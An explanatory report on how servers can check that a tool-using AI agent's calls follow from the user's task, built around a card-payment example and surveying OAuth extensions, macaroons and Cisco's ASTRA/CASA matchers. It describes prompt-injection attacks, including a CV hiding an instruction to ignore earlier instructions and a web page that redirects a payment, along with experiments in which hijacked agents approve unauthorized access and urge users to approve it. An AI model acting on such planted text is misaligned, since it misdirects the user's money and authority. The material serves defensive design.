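# Faithful execution by tool-using agents: how servers can check that each call follows from the user's task

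## The problem: a server that cannot trust the agent calling it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task by calling tools on servers. The user gives the task in ordinary language, such as a request to pay a bill. The servers are independent services, such as a bank or a shop, and each one accepts or refuses the agent's requests separately. Execution is faithful when every call the servers accept is a step that the user's task implies. This is hard to ensure because everything between the user and the servers passes through the agent, so anyone who gains control of the agent can send a bank requests that the user never made.

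A call is one request to a server. It consists of an operator, the tool the agent invokes (e.g. transfer), and operands, the values the agent passes to it (e.g. 300 dollars, to this account). Many agents make their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which servers list their tools and agents invoke them. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to its release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, a growing share of which take actions.

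The MCP release notes also include a sample call. It contains the protocol version, the name of the tool (search), the argument (the word "otters"), and the name and version of the software that sent it. It does not include the user's task, so the call shows a server what the agent is requesting but not why. Adding the agent's digital signature would prove which agent sent the call, but not whether the user asked for it. A digital signature is a code computed from a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that message.

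### One task and four calls

In *PAuth*, a proposal for a new kind of authorization, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask how every server can ensure that every incoming call, including its operator and operands, "is a step precisely implied by the user's task". If every server can do this, together they ensure faithful execution, whatever the agent tries. This requirement covers only the calls that servers receive, so an agent that looks up a balance and then gives up without paying the bill does not violate faithful execution in this sense.

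Their main example, slightly reworded, is this task: "If my Citi card balance is over 1000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." Citi issued the user's credit card, and Chase holds the money. Suppose the balance is 1200 dollars. A faithful agent asks Citi for the balance, checks that it is over 1000 dollars, divides it by four and asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars to Citi.

Chase sees only the last of these steps. Whether 300 is the right amount depends on a number that another company holds and on a condition that appears nowhere in the call. Had the balance been 1204 dollars, the right amount would have been 301. Had it been 900, no transfer at all would follow from the task. Four calls to Chase, all with the balance at 1200, bring out what a check has to do:

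| Call to Chase | Name | Does the task imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer 300 dollars to Citi | the right call | Yes |
| Transfer 301 dollars to Citi | the wrong amount | No: a quarter of 1200 is 300 |
| Transfer 300 dollars to John | the wrong payee | No: the task names only Citi |
| Transfer 300 dollars to Citi a second time | the repetition | No: the task asks for one payment |

Sharma and colleagues put the first three to Chase in their own example. The repetition differs because its operator and operands exactly match those of the right call, and only the history makes it wrong. Surapani and colleagues include the execution count in what an authorization should consider, since a call that is valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. MCP gives a server little help with this because, since the July 2026 release, the protocol has had no sessions to link one request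 to another. Chase would need its own record of what it has already paid and for which task. It would also have to allow for an honest agent that lost its connection and resent the call without knowing that the first had gone through.

A server can wrongly accept a call that the task does not imply, or wrongly refuse one that it does. A bank that refused every call would never make the first error, but no agent could use it. In practice, refusing a call often means asking the user to confirm it, and Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead users to approve mechanically. A check that questions correct calls too often therefore trains users to approve incorrect ones as well, such as a payment to the wrong payee.

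### What can go wrong between the user and the bank

Sharma and colleagues treat the agent as untrusted. It may be malicious from the start or come under an attacker's control later, and the servers do not rely on how it works internally. Ordinary errors also count, since a language model that recalls the balance incorrectly can produce the wrong amount without any attacker.

The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in a web page, message or tool result as if the user had written it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may follow it. This can happen because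 a language model receives the user's words and the stranger's words as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whereas a database can keep commands separate from the data they act on. David C therefore thinks it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection. In the running task, a page that the agent reads on its way to Chase might state that card payments now go to John's account, and an agent that followed this text would send the payment to the wrong payee.

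*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections? (2026)* measured how often such attacks succeeded in a public competition. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 percent. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several newer generations have appeared since, so the exact figures are dated. But even a 0.5 percent rate means one success in 200 attempts, and an attacker can try again with little effort. More training on known attacks does not reliably solve the problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports research in which such training made agents easier to hijack, and notes that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Underhill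 (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals have begun to build tools for injecting prompts into agents.

Attackers who use malware don't need to persuade the model. *MalTool (2026)* examines harmful tools that users install themselves and that the agent then picks during normal work. The agent runs such a tool because it appears to suit the task, and the harmful code runs with it, so the attack doesn't require a flaw in the agent's software. Attackers can also reach the software around the agent. *Rewriting the Response Path (2026)* points to the LiteLLM incident, in which malicious code got into a package that relays traffic between agents and language models. Code in that position could send Chase any of the three wrong calls, including the repetition, without involving the model.

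The application that connects the model to the servers can also be dishonest or defective. *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (El Helou, Ryder and colleagues, 2026), from Cisco, describes what such an application can do. It can send a transfer when the model asked for a balance, change the destination of a transfer the model requested, or tell the model that a balance is 0 when the bank returned 1234 dollars. A false balance matters for the running task because it can make a well-behaved model produce a wrong call. If the application reports Citi's balance as 1204, the model divides correctly, gets 301 and cannot detect the error.

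The routers that many agents use to reach a model through a single access point pose a similar danger. *The Proxy Knows Too Much (2026)* explains that a router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the model's provider. The router therefore holds every prompt, reply and tool result in plain text, and the agent cannot tell the provider's reply from a substitute. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development? (2026)* cites a study by Liu and colleagues that found malicious routers in use that could manipulate tool calls or steal secrets. To Chase, the model, the application, the installed tools and the router are one sender, and a fault in any of them reaches the bank as the same kind of request.

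Other servers may be hostile as well. A shop or a news site can return misleading text to steer the agent or to make it and other servers accept a false Citi balance. Sharma and colleagues assume that a server gives true data when it is the authority for that data, so Citi's report of a Citi balance can be trusted, but another server's report of it may be false. Without some such assumption the problem would have no solution, since Chase has no other source for the balance. Their paper also excludes disputes that would exist without any agent, such as a price that changes halfway through a purchase, and assumes basics such as encrypted connections and a screen that shows the user the true task. Surapani and colleagues consider a wider range of threats, including users who give instructions beyond their own authority and insiders who hand out credentials that are too broad.

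### Why the user's trust does not help the bank

A user may have good reason to trust an agent that has paid the card correctly for months, but that record does little to help Chase judge a single call. An agent that obeyed a hostile web page a minute ago still uses the same format and credentials. Surapani and colleagues observe that a service which checks requests on arrival can often identify only who holds the credential, not the chain of people and programs behind it. From that information, the service cannot tell an agent with excellent defences against prompt injection from one with none.

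A note from the agent stating that the user's task requires a call would be only as reliable as the agent itself. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the servers have to know the task, because otherwise they would have to trust the agent's own report that it is being faithful. This reduces the user's privacy, since every server involved reads what the user asked for. When it comes to privacy, however, Sharma and colleagues assume that the agent is not hostile, as people who use agents today already do. It is therefore consistent for a user to trust an agent with their private affairs while the bank treats every call from it as suspect.

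Asking the user works only if the question reaches the user by a route the agent does not control. The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. Those prompts run on the agent's side, so Chase cannot see whether one appeared. Under the July 2026 release, a server can also reply that it needs more input before proceeding. The client then resends the call with the answers attached, so a compromised client could supply the answers itself.

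### The confused deputy

Security engineers met a simpler form of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept statistics in a file in a protected directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

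The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. One obvious repair, banning output to the protected directory, would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Another, a new command that let a program choose between its two authorities, helped until some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only through a reference that the user had been able to supply. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in a programming-language setting, in *On access control,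 capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

An agent with access to a user's Chase account is a deputy of this sort, since it holds the user's authority and reads text from strangers. A web page that supplies John's account number can misdirect that authority, just as the Tymshare user did by supplying the name of the billing file. Surapani and colleagues note that the modern case is harder because the deputy's decisions are probabilistic, the authority passes through several parties, and the hostile request is buried in a document or an email. David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could mark each with the authority it needed. A language model's decisions aren't divided into lines of code that could be marked this way.

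Capabilities would only partly solve Chase's problem. A reference that permitted transfers only to Citi would block a transfer to the wrong payee, but not one for the wrong amount. A reference for exactly 300 dollars would block both, but somebody would first have to work out that amount, which requires knowing Citi's balance and reading the task correctly.

### Permission for a task and standing rules

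Banks already restrict what customers and programs can do. They set transfer limits and keep lists of approved payees, and OAuth, the usual standard for letting software act on a user's account, ties permission to a kind of action. Sharma and colleagues class policies that someone writes in advance, without regard to any particular task, as access control. Authorization in their sense answers a narrower question: what may this agent do for this task? (Usage varies. For Surapani and colleagues access control is the machinery that expresses and enforces authorization, whatever the rules are about.)

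A call can comply with a standing rule without following from the user's task. Suppose an account allows transfers of up to 500 dollars, and the user tells the agent to send 100. A transfer of 499 is within the limit, but it is not what the user asked for.

The same limit, applied to each transfer, would let all four test calls through. Tighter rules catch some of them. A list of approved payees that contains Citi and not John stops the wrong payee. A cap of 500 dollars a day stops the repetition, because two payments of 300 make 600, but it would also refuse the correct payment whenever the card balance rose above 2000 dollars. None of these rules stops the wrong amount. To stop 301 dollars and allow 300, a rule would have to follow the Citi balance from day to day, and it would then no longer be a standing rule. Access control still limits the damage when everything else fails, and Sharma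 and colleagues expect it to work together with checks based on the task. Standing rules would set the outer limits, and the task would determine which calls are allowed within them.

### Why a solution is plausible: the escrow company

A bank would have to check a calculation it did not perform, on data it does not hold, for a purpose it knows only from a sentence. To show that this is not too much to ask, Sharma and colleagues give the example of buying a house, where separate institutions already do something close to it. An escrow company coordinates the inspector, the appraiser, the lender, the county recorder and the seller. The buyer signs a contract that sets out the steps, their conditions and the sums to compute, such as taxes and the mortgage balance, and the escrow company carries it out.

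Each party to the sale acts when the signed contract and the current state of the sale call for the step, without asking the buyer whether the escrow company has a general permission to make payments. If a request is unexpected, the parties ask the buyer a specific question. Once the sale closes, the escrow company no longer has the power to act for the buyer. In the running task, the user is the buyer, the task is the contract, the agent is the escrow company, and Citi and Chase are among the institutions that deal with it.

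The escrow analogy understates the problem in some respects. An escrow company has a reputation and legal duties, while the agent may be under an attacker's control. The task is also one hurriedly typed sentence rather than a contract carefully drafted by lawyers, though the paper treats its possible ambiguity as a separate problem. The paper also draws a comparison with smart contracts, which are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that call one another without the user approving each call. They need no trusted go-between because the network guarantees that every program runs as written. Agents run without that guarantee, so the servers would have to do the checking themselves. Chase would need the task in a form the agent cannot have altered, and evidence that Citi really reported 1200 dollars that is reliable even when the agent is lying.

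## OAuth scopes: permission for a kind of action

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines the version of OAuth in general use. Before OAuth, a customer who wanted another company's program to use their account usually gave it their password. The program then had the same access as the customer, who could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other program using it. OAuth gives each program its own credential with limited permissions. Hardt's example is a printing service that collects a user's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning the user's password.

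### From the consent page to the token

In the running task, the agent takes the place of the printing service and Chase takes the place of the photo site. The usual sequence has five steps:

1. The agent sends the user's browser to Chase with a request that names the agent and the scope it wants, such as "transfer".
2. The user logs in to Chase and sees a consent page, which asks whether to grant the agent this scope.
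3. If the user agrees, Chase sends the browser back to the agent with a code that works once and soon expires.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, a string that stands for the scope and a period of validity.
5. The agent attaches the token to each call. Chase executes the call if the token is valid and its scope covers the operator.

The agent would go through the same steps with Citi to get permission to read the card balance.

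A scope is a short text label whose meaning the service defines. Services normally define one for each kind of action, such as listing contacts or making a transfer, so a scope specifies the operator but not the operands. Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Chase can also issue a refresh token, which lets the agent get new access tokens later without another consent page.

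With a transfer scope, Chase accepts all four test calls because each is a transfer with a valid token, and Chase has nothing else to compare it with. Sharma and colleagues simulated attacks that kept the operator and changed the amount or the recipient, and every such call passed this kind of check. The token also keeps working after the card payment, until it expires or the user revokes it.

This design suits the printing service. A user who connects it knows roughly what it will do with the photos, so permission for a kind of action is close to permission for a purpose. But a general agent's purpose changes with every task. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources on how agents identify themselves and found that OAuth has no way to relate scopes to an agent's capabilities. Many organizations lack even the control that scopes provide. Otsuka and colleagues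 cite figures that put the share running their agents on shared keys at 45.6 percent.

### Exact values in the request

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, extends OAuth so that a request can contain exact values. The standard adds a structured field in which a program can ask, for example, to transfer 123.50 euros to Merchant A at a particular account number. The consent page shows the user these details, and the bank later checks the payment against what the user approved.

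Suppose the agent reads Citi's balance, works out the payment and asks Chase for permission to transfer 300 dollars to Citi. Once the user approves, Chase can refuse a transfer of 301 dollars or a payment to John. It may not refuse a second transfer of 300 dollars to Citi, because the standard has no common field for how many times a permission applies. But each service defines its own types of request, so Chase could make a payment permission valid only once.

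However, the agent fills in the request, so a hijacked agent could ask for permission to send 301 dollars, or to pay John. Only the user could then catch the error. The user might notice John's name on the consent page, but to see that 301 is wrong, they would have to know the balance and do a division. Under RFC 9396, programs sign their requests where tampering is a concern. Here the program is the agent, so the signature would prove only that the agent made the request.

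Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a draft from Raiffeisen Bank International, notes that programs have to learn each service's request types through separate agreements, and proposes a way to discover them automatically. Relying on separate agreements is a bigger practical obstacle for an agent that constantly connects to new servers than for an app built to work with one bank. Lodderstedt and colleagues also offer no standard method for deciding whether one request would grant more access than another, because the answer depends on how each service defines its fields.

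### Tokens tied to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a different extension, which guards against the use of stolen tokens by tying each token to a secret key that the program keeps. With each request, the program sends a new signed proof that covers the type of web request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who copies the token but not the key cannot use it. This is useful for an agent that deals with many servers, because a dishonest server could otherwise reuse a token it receives at another server.

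A hijacked agent already has the key, so the attacker doesn't need to steal anything. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run code inside the program can produce valid proofs. Prompt injection achieves the same result without any code, because the agent itself signs the wrong call. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the message, which is where a transfer's amount and payee would normally be. The proof's unique identifier lets Chase reject a copy, but it doesn't stop an agent from paying Citi twice, because the agent makes a new proof for each payment.

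### Tokens with added conditions

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token that lets any holder add conditions but not remove them. Chase might issue a macaroon for transfers, and the user's software might add "only to Citi" and "at most 500 dollars" before passing it to the agent.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Nobody can work back from the code to the key. Chase starts with a secret key K that only it knows, and each code then serves as the key for the next:

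- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payee is Citi")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount is at most 500")

The macaroon contains the identifier, the two conditions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The agent could add another condition by using s₂ as the key, but to remove the $500 limit it would need s₁, which it cannot recover from s₂. Chase recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the code in the macaroon, and then checks each condition against the call.

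These two conditions stop the payment to John but allow the payment of 301 dollars. A condition can also require proof from another service, which can attach further conditions to that proof. Birgisson and colleagues use this mainly for logins, such as when a forum gives a user access to a stored file on condition that a separate login service confirms who the user is. In the running task, the user's software could add a condition that Citi must confirm that the balance is above 1000 dollars and that the payment is a quarter of it. Citi would look up the balance, find 1200 dollars, and return a proof with the condition "amount is 300". Chase would then refuse a payment of 301 dollars without learning the balance.

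Someone would still have to turn the user's sentence into these conditions, and Citi would have to offer a service that certifies fractions of balances. The agent shouldn't do the translation, because a hijacked agent would leave out any condition that blocked it. For the same reason, the agent must never hold the original macaroon, which lacks the conditions.

The table below assumes that the user approved the correct values and that the user's software, not the agent, added the conditions.

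| Permission | Right call | Wrong amount | Wrong payee | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer scope | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Transfer scope with DPoP | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| RFC 9396: 300 dollars to Citi | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Refused only if Chase makes the permission valid once |
| Macaroon: Citi only, at most 500 dollars | Accepted | Accepted | Refused | Accepted |
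| Macaroon: Citi only, amount certified by Citi | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Refused only if Chase keeps count |

### How far finer permissions can go

Sharma and colleagues argue that scopes, however refined, can only authorize a kind of action rather than a particular call, because operands form too many combinations, amounts vary continuously, and some values exist only once the task is under way.

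There are too many combinations of payee and amount for a bank to define a scope for each. For a customer with 20 payees, covering every amount up to 500 dollars, to the cent, would take a million scopes. Broader scopes, such as "transfers up to 500 dollars", shorten the list but can't distinguish a transfer of 300 dollars from one of 301. Sharma and colleagues raise the same objection to RFC 9396, but it is much weaker there because a field for the amount can hold any number, so the bank doesn't need to list amounts or divide them into ranges.

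Values that depend on other servers are a more serious problem. When the user types the running task, the agent hasn't yet asked Citi for the balance, so no permission request can contain the 300. The agent can wait to ask for permission until it knows the number, but then the user has to check a calculation in the middle of the task. A bank could define a field for a formula, since RFC 9396 lets services define their own fields. But Chase would need a trustworthy copy of Citi's balance to evaluate the formula, and RFC 9396 doesn't provide one. Macaroons come closer because they can involve Citi in the decision. Finer permissions may therefore be able to express such a task, but none of these extensions provides a way to get from the user's sentence to the right permission.

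When the user states a task's values at the outset, RFC 9396 may well be enough. Sharma and colleagues use the task "transfer 100 dollars to Bob" to show that an ordinary scope is far too broad. With RFC 9396, one consent page can show exactly that payment, and the bank can enforce it. The same would work for a month's rent or a bill with a printed total. Sharma and colleagues object that every call would need its own permission, so users would end up confirming each step. For a task with a single payment, however, this requires little more effort from the user than PAuth, which also relies on the user to review each task before submitting it. One request can also list several payments, provided the same bank handles them all. RFC 9396 becomes less suitable as a task involves more servers, each with its own consent page, or more values that the user doesn't know in advance.

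### The same request under four permissions

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much harm narrow permissions prevent once an agent has been compromised. A language model may choose differently on each run, so in ordinary tests a defence can look effective only because the model happened not to make a harmful request. Hagverdiyev therefore had the model choose a request once, after it had read text planted by an attacker, and submitted that identical request under four conditions, resetting the test server each time. One condition used a bearer token with no limits on actions or resources, and another used a token limited to those the task needed. A third added DPoP to the limited token, and the fourth had Open Policy Agent, a separate program that evaluates rules, decide whether to allow the request.

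The 128 scenarios involved files, calendars, email and payments, and each of five small models attempted every scenario ten times. The models chose requests outside the task 2,054 times. With the broad token, 1,649 of those requests took effect and the rest failed for other reasons. The share of decisions that led to harm ranged from 8.9 percent for Qwen3 4B to 37.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Under each of the three limited conditions, no harmful request took effect, and the server refused none of the 2,463 requests that the task permitted.

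Hagverdiyev points out that a server that correctly enforces a correct list should produce a result of zero. The researcher supplied that list for every scenario, so the experiment does not test whether anyone can derive one from a user's words. DPoP and Open Policy Agent prevented no harm beyond what the limits prevented. The limits covered only actions and resources, so they would catch the wrong payee if the payee's account counted as the resource, but not the wrong amount. In an earlier trial, a model repeated a legitimate payment under such limits.

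A smaller test used six tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with limited ones. The agent, a small Llama model, completed the user's task in only five of the runs with broad permissions and six of those with limited ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of how limits affect useful work.

### When the agent gives the consent

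OAuth relies on the user to decide on the consent page, but an agent working in a browser where the user is logged in can click the approval button itself. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested whether text on a web page could lead agents to do this. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a short note on the page presented approving an outside application as part of the work. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish some setup, and the page supplied the address where the service would send the account's billing data. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The unauthorized action went through in all 73 runs without a defence, and in none of the 92 runs where harmless text replaced the note.

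Hossen first tried telling the model that only the user's task could authorize an approval. Seven of ten attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded. On another version of the pages, which labelled the planted text as untrusted and used standard consent wording, one in ten succeeded. A developer who had tested only that version would have overestimated how well the instruction worked.

The other defence was a check on the server. Before the agent starts, the server receives a list of the approvals the task allows, and it refuses all others. In all 70 further attack runs, the agent sent the unauthorized request, often more than once, and the server refused all 103 requests. The server accepted the action in all 73 runs where the task named it. In a harder test, the task named one account and the page asked for access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five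 runs, and the server refused each time.

In 30 of the 70 attack runs, a program computed the list from the text of the task alone. In the other 40, Hossen wrote the list into the test's configuration. The program recognizes only two fixed forms of task and allows nothing for any other text. This blocks the attacks, but it would also refuse the card payment in the running task, because the user's sentence matches neither form. Hossen notes that a program able to read ordinary language would make its own errors, each leading to a wrongly accepted or refused call.

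The experiment is also relevant to RFC 9396. A consent page that shows "300 dollars to John" doesn't protect the user if the agent can approve the payment. The approval request again needs to reach the user through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as a separate device. Hossen's test service didn't require a login or second confirmation at the moment of approval, so the results don't show how well either would work.

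### Asking about every call

Instead of relying on permissions granted in advance, a server could also ask the user to approve each call as it arrives, showing the actual amount and payee. An existing OAuth-based method sends these approval requests over a separate channel, typically to the user's phone. Otsuka and colleagues argue that this method cannot keep up with agents. Sharma and colleagues expect users who face a stream of detailed requests to switch on automatic approval, which would remove the protection. Neither paper includes measurements to support its claim.

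Users asked to approve every call would plausibly stop checking them. In the benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built for PAuth, 44 of 100 tasks need at least three calls and 26 need at least five. Someone who gave an agent ten five-call tasks a day would get fifty approval requests, nearly all for correct calls. Some would concern intermediate results that the user never mentioned. To judge "Transfer 301 dollars to Citi?", the user would have to look up the card balance and divide it by four, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Approving without checking takes a second and is almost always right, so users have little reason to start checking.

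People also approve the wrong thing when a service asks only once. Hossen describes consent phishing, in which attackers register an application and lure people into approving it on a provider's genuine consent page. A hijacked agent can also encourage users to approve the wrong thing. In 49 of the 53 runs in which the server blocked an unauthorized grant of access, the agent's final report listed approving that access as a next step. The experiment involved no human users, so it cannot show how many would have followed the advice, but the advice would have come from their own assistant, as part of the answer to a task they had set. Users would have more reason to take each question seriously if the server asked only about calls that depart from the task, because a question would then be a sign that something had gone wrong.

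## ASTRA and CASA: a language model judges whether a tool fits the task

Hossen's program could work out the permitted approvals only for tasks in two fixed forms. A language model can read almost any sentence, so it could do the same for the card payment. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues at Cisco, October 2025) proposed adding such a model to OAuth's authorization server, the component that issues access tokens. The model compares each tool an agent requests with the user's task, and the server issues a token only if the tool fits the task. In 2026 the group extended the design to conversations and to the traffic around the agent, under the name CASA (Continuous Agent Semantic Authorization).

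Both designs are forms of task-based access control, which ties permissions to a piece of work instead of a person's role. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) traces the idea to a 1997 paper by Thomas and Sandhu. Traditionally, a central service uses a table to look up which tools a task needs, and permission to use them ends with the task. Nobody can list every task a user might type, so the Cisco designs replace the table with a model's judgment.

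In an example from slides by Cisco (2026), an employee asks an agent for next Monday off. The personnel system has three tools: one sets a day off, one sets an on-call day, and one approves an employee's monthly hours. The agent gets access only to the first.

### How the server learns the task

The authorization server needs the user's words in a form the agent hasn't altered. El Helou and colleagues therefore put a trusted proxy, a relay program, between the user and the agent:

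1. The user sends the task to the proxy, which keeps the text and passes it to the agent with an identification number.
2. The agent decides which tools it needs and sends the proxy a request for access, quoting the number.
3. The proxy attaches the original text and forwards the request to the authorization server.
4. A matcher at the authorization server compares the text with each requested tool.
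5. If they fit, the server issues a token through the proxy, and the agent uses it to call the tool directly.

In one example, a user wants a list of the search services in a company's cloud account. The agent requests the tool that lists them and a second tool that lists the company's subscriptions. An ordinary authorization server would grant both requests if the agent's standing permissions covered them, but the matcher should refuse the second.

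Fleming and colleagues, also at Cisco, have the agent submit the goal to the authorization service. They acknowledge that a malicious agent could word the goal to get more access. The proxy prevents this, but it becomes part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A company can run the proxy and the authorization server itself, but Chase would have to rely on a proxy that somebody else might run. El Helou and colleagues do not specify how the proxy and the agent establish trust.

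### Two ways to compare a task with a tool

The first matcher uses embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model reads the task and writes a description of the ideal tool for it. The matcher compares the embedding of this description with those of all the available tools. It approves the requested tool only if it is the closest match and the similarity exceeds a threshold. Since only one tool can be the closest match, this method can't approve both Citi's balance lookup and Chase's transfer, which the running task needs.

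In the second matcher, a language model receives the task and the requested tool's name and description, and judges whether the tool is appropriate. The prompt specifies that a tool can be appropriate without being sufficient for the whole task. This method doesn't require a list of the other tools, and because the model judges each tool separately, it can approve several for one task.

### The ASTRA tests

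El Helou and colleagues built a dataset called ASTRA to test the matchers, because existing collections did not include both suitable and unsuitable requests. They drew on 12 public MCP servers with 352 tools in total. For each selection of one, two or three tools from the same server, GPT-4o wrote three tasks that required those tools without asking for them outright. This produced 1,056 tasks each for one, two and three tools.

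The researchers paired the tasks with the right tools and with wrong ones chosen at random. Four-fifths of the wrong tools came from the same server as the right ones, and the rest came from other servers. Wrong tools from the same server are harder to reject. The final test used servers that had not been used to tune the matchers.

GPT-4o was also the judging model. In the table below, recall is the share of suitable tools that it approved, and precision is the share of approved tools that were suitable. The last column is calculated from the recall figures, assuming that errors on different tools are independent.

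| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Chance that every needed tool is approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Two | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 67% |
| Three | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 19% |

The embedding matcher, which the group tested only on single-tool tasks, had a precision of 0.99 but a recall of 0.55. It almost never approved an unsuitable tool, but it refused nearly half of the suitable ones.

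An agent usually can't finish a task if it lacks one of the necessary tools, so the matcher has to approve all of them. If a task needs three tools and recall is 0.57 for each, the chance of getting all three is 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57, or about 19 percent. When El Helou and colleagues combined the results for all of a task's tools, the rate of wrong refusals was 0.78, close to the 0.81 that this calculation predicts. To approve every tool in 95 percent of three-tool tasks, a matcher would need a recall of about 0.98 for each tool.

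The need to find several tools per task explains only part of the decline. If recall for each tool had stayed at 0.99, about 97 percent of three-tool tasks would still have received all their tools. The individual judgments also became harder, because the tasks gave only indirect clues to some of the tools. For example, the matcher had to infer three tools from a task that asked for a synthesis of recent findings on AI diagnostic tools from "both preprint and peer-reviewed sources".

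On Toucan, a public dataset whose tasks often spell out each step, recall for three-tool tasks was 0.86. The running task mentions both the balance and the payment, so it is probably closer to these easier tasks. People who don't know what tools exist are more likely to write tasks like ASTRA's.

The judging model also approved unsuitable tools more often as tasks required more tools. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it approved roughly 7 percent of unsuitable tools for one-tool tasks, 10 percent for two-tool tasks and 13 percent for three-tool tasks.

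A server could refer doubtful or risky cases to a person. Fleming and colleagues propose that the judging model estimate its own uncertainty and calculate a risk score from the tools involved. A human security officer would decide whenever either figure exceeded its threshold. In one example, a plan to isolate a compromised database needs a firewall tool with a risk of 9.5 out of 10, which is above the threshold of 8, so the plan goes to the officer. A request to post a count of new sales leads scores 3 and goes through automatically.

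They report no experiments, and they leave matching the model's stated uncertainty to its actual error rate for future work. The risk scores are also assigned to tools rather than to individual calls. If Chase rated its transfer tool above the threshold, the officer would have to review a $3 transfer as well as a $3,000 one.

### CASA's five exact checks

CASA surrounds the application that runs the agent with an interception layer, through which all messages between the user, the language model and the servers must pass. The layer keeps a record of these messages and uses it for five exact comparisons, none of which involves a model's judgment:

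| Check | What the layer compares | Example of what it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | The tool descriptions that the application gives the model, with those from the server | The application describes the transfer tool to the model as a balance lookup |
| Request | An outgoing call, with whether the model requested any call | The application looks up a balance after the model replied only with text |
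| Tool name | The tool in the outgoing call, with the tool the model requested | The application replaces a balance lookup with a transfer |
| Operands | The values in the outgoing call, with the values the model requested | The application changes a transfer's destination account |
| Results | The data passed to the model, with the server's reply | The application reports a balance of 0 instead of 1234 dollars |

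These checks guard against the dishonest or defective application described earlier. They are reliable because each only tests whether two records match. Some applications legitimately make fixed calls that no model requests, so an operator can exempt tools from the request check.

In the CASA paper, El Helou and colleagues also show an attack that passes all five. A user asks for an account balance, and the application adds a hidden instruction telling the model to transfer 100 dollars to another account first. The model requests the transfer, and the application sends that request unchanged. The tool, the operands and the results all match the record because the attacker influenced the model before it made the request. Instructions injected through a web page could have the same effect.

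### Extracting the task from a conversation

CASA's semantic check is meant to catch such attacks by comparing the requested tool with the user's purpose, which may be spread over several messages. A user might mention the card first, give the 1000-dollar condition later and then lower the share to pay from a half to a quarter. One model therefore condenses the conversation into a single request at the interception layer, and a second model at the authorization server judges the tool against that request. The server doesn't receive the conversation itself, which reduces cost and protects some of the user's privacy.

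The first model's instructions are meant to keep the agent from adding to the task. The agent's messages may clarify what the user meant, but they don't count as requests. If the agent proposes an extra step and the user only answers "thanks", the model should leave that step out of the task. When the user's instructions conflict, the latest one applies. The model should also preserve names and other concrete details. Any error at this stage carries over to the second model, which cannot check the request against the conversation.

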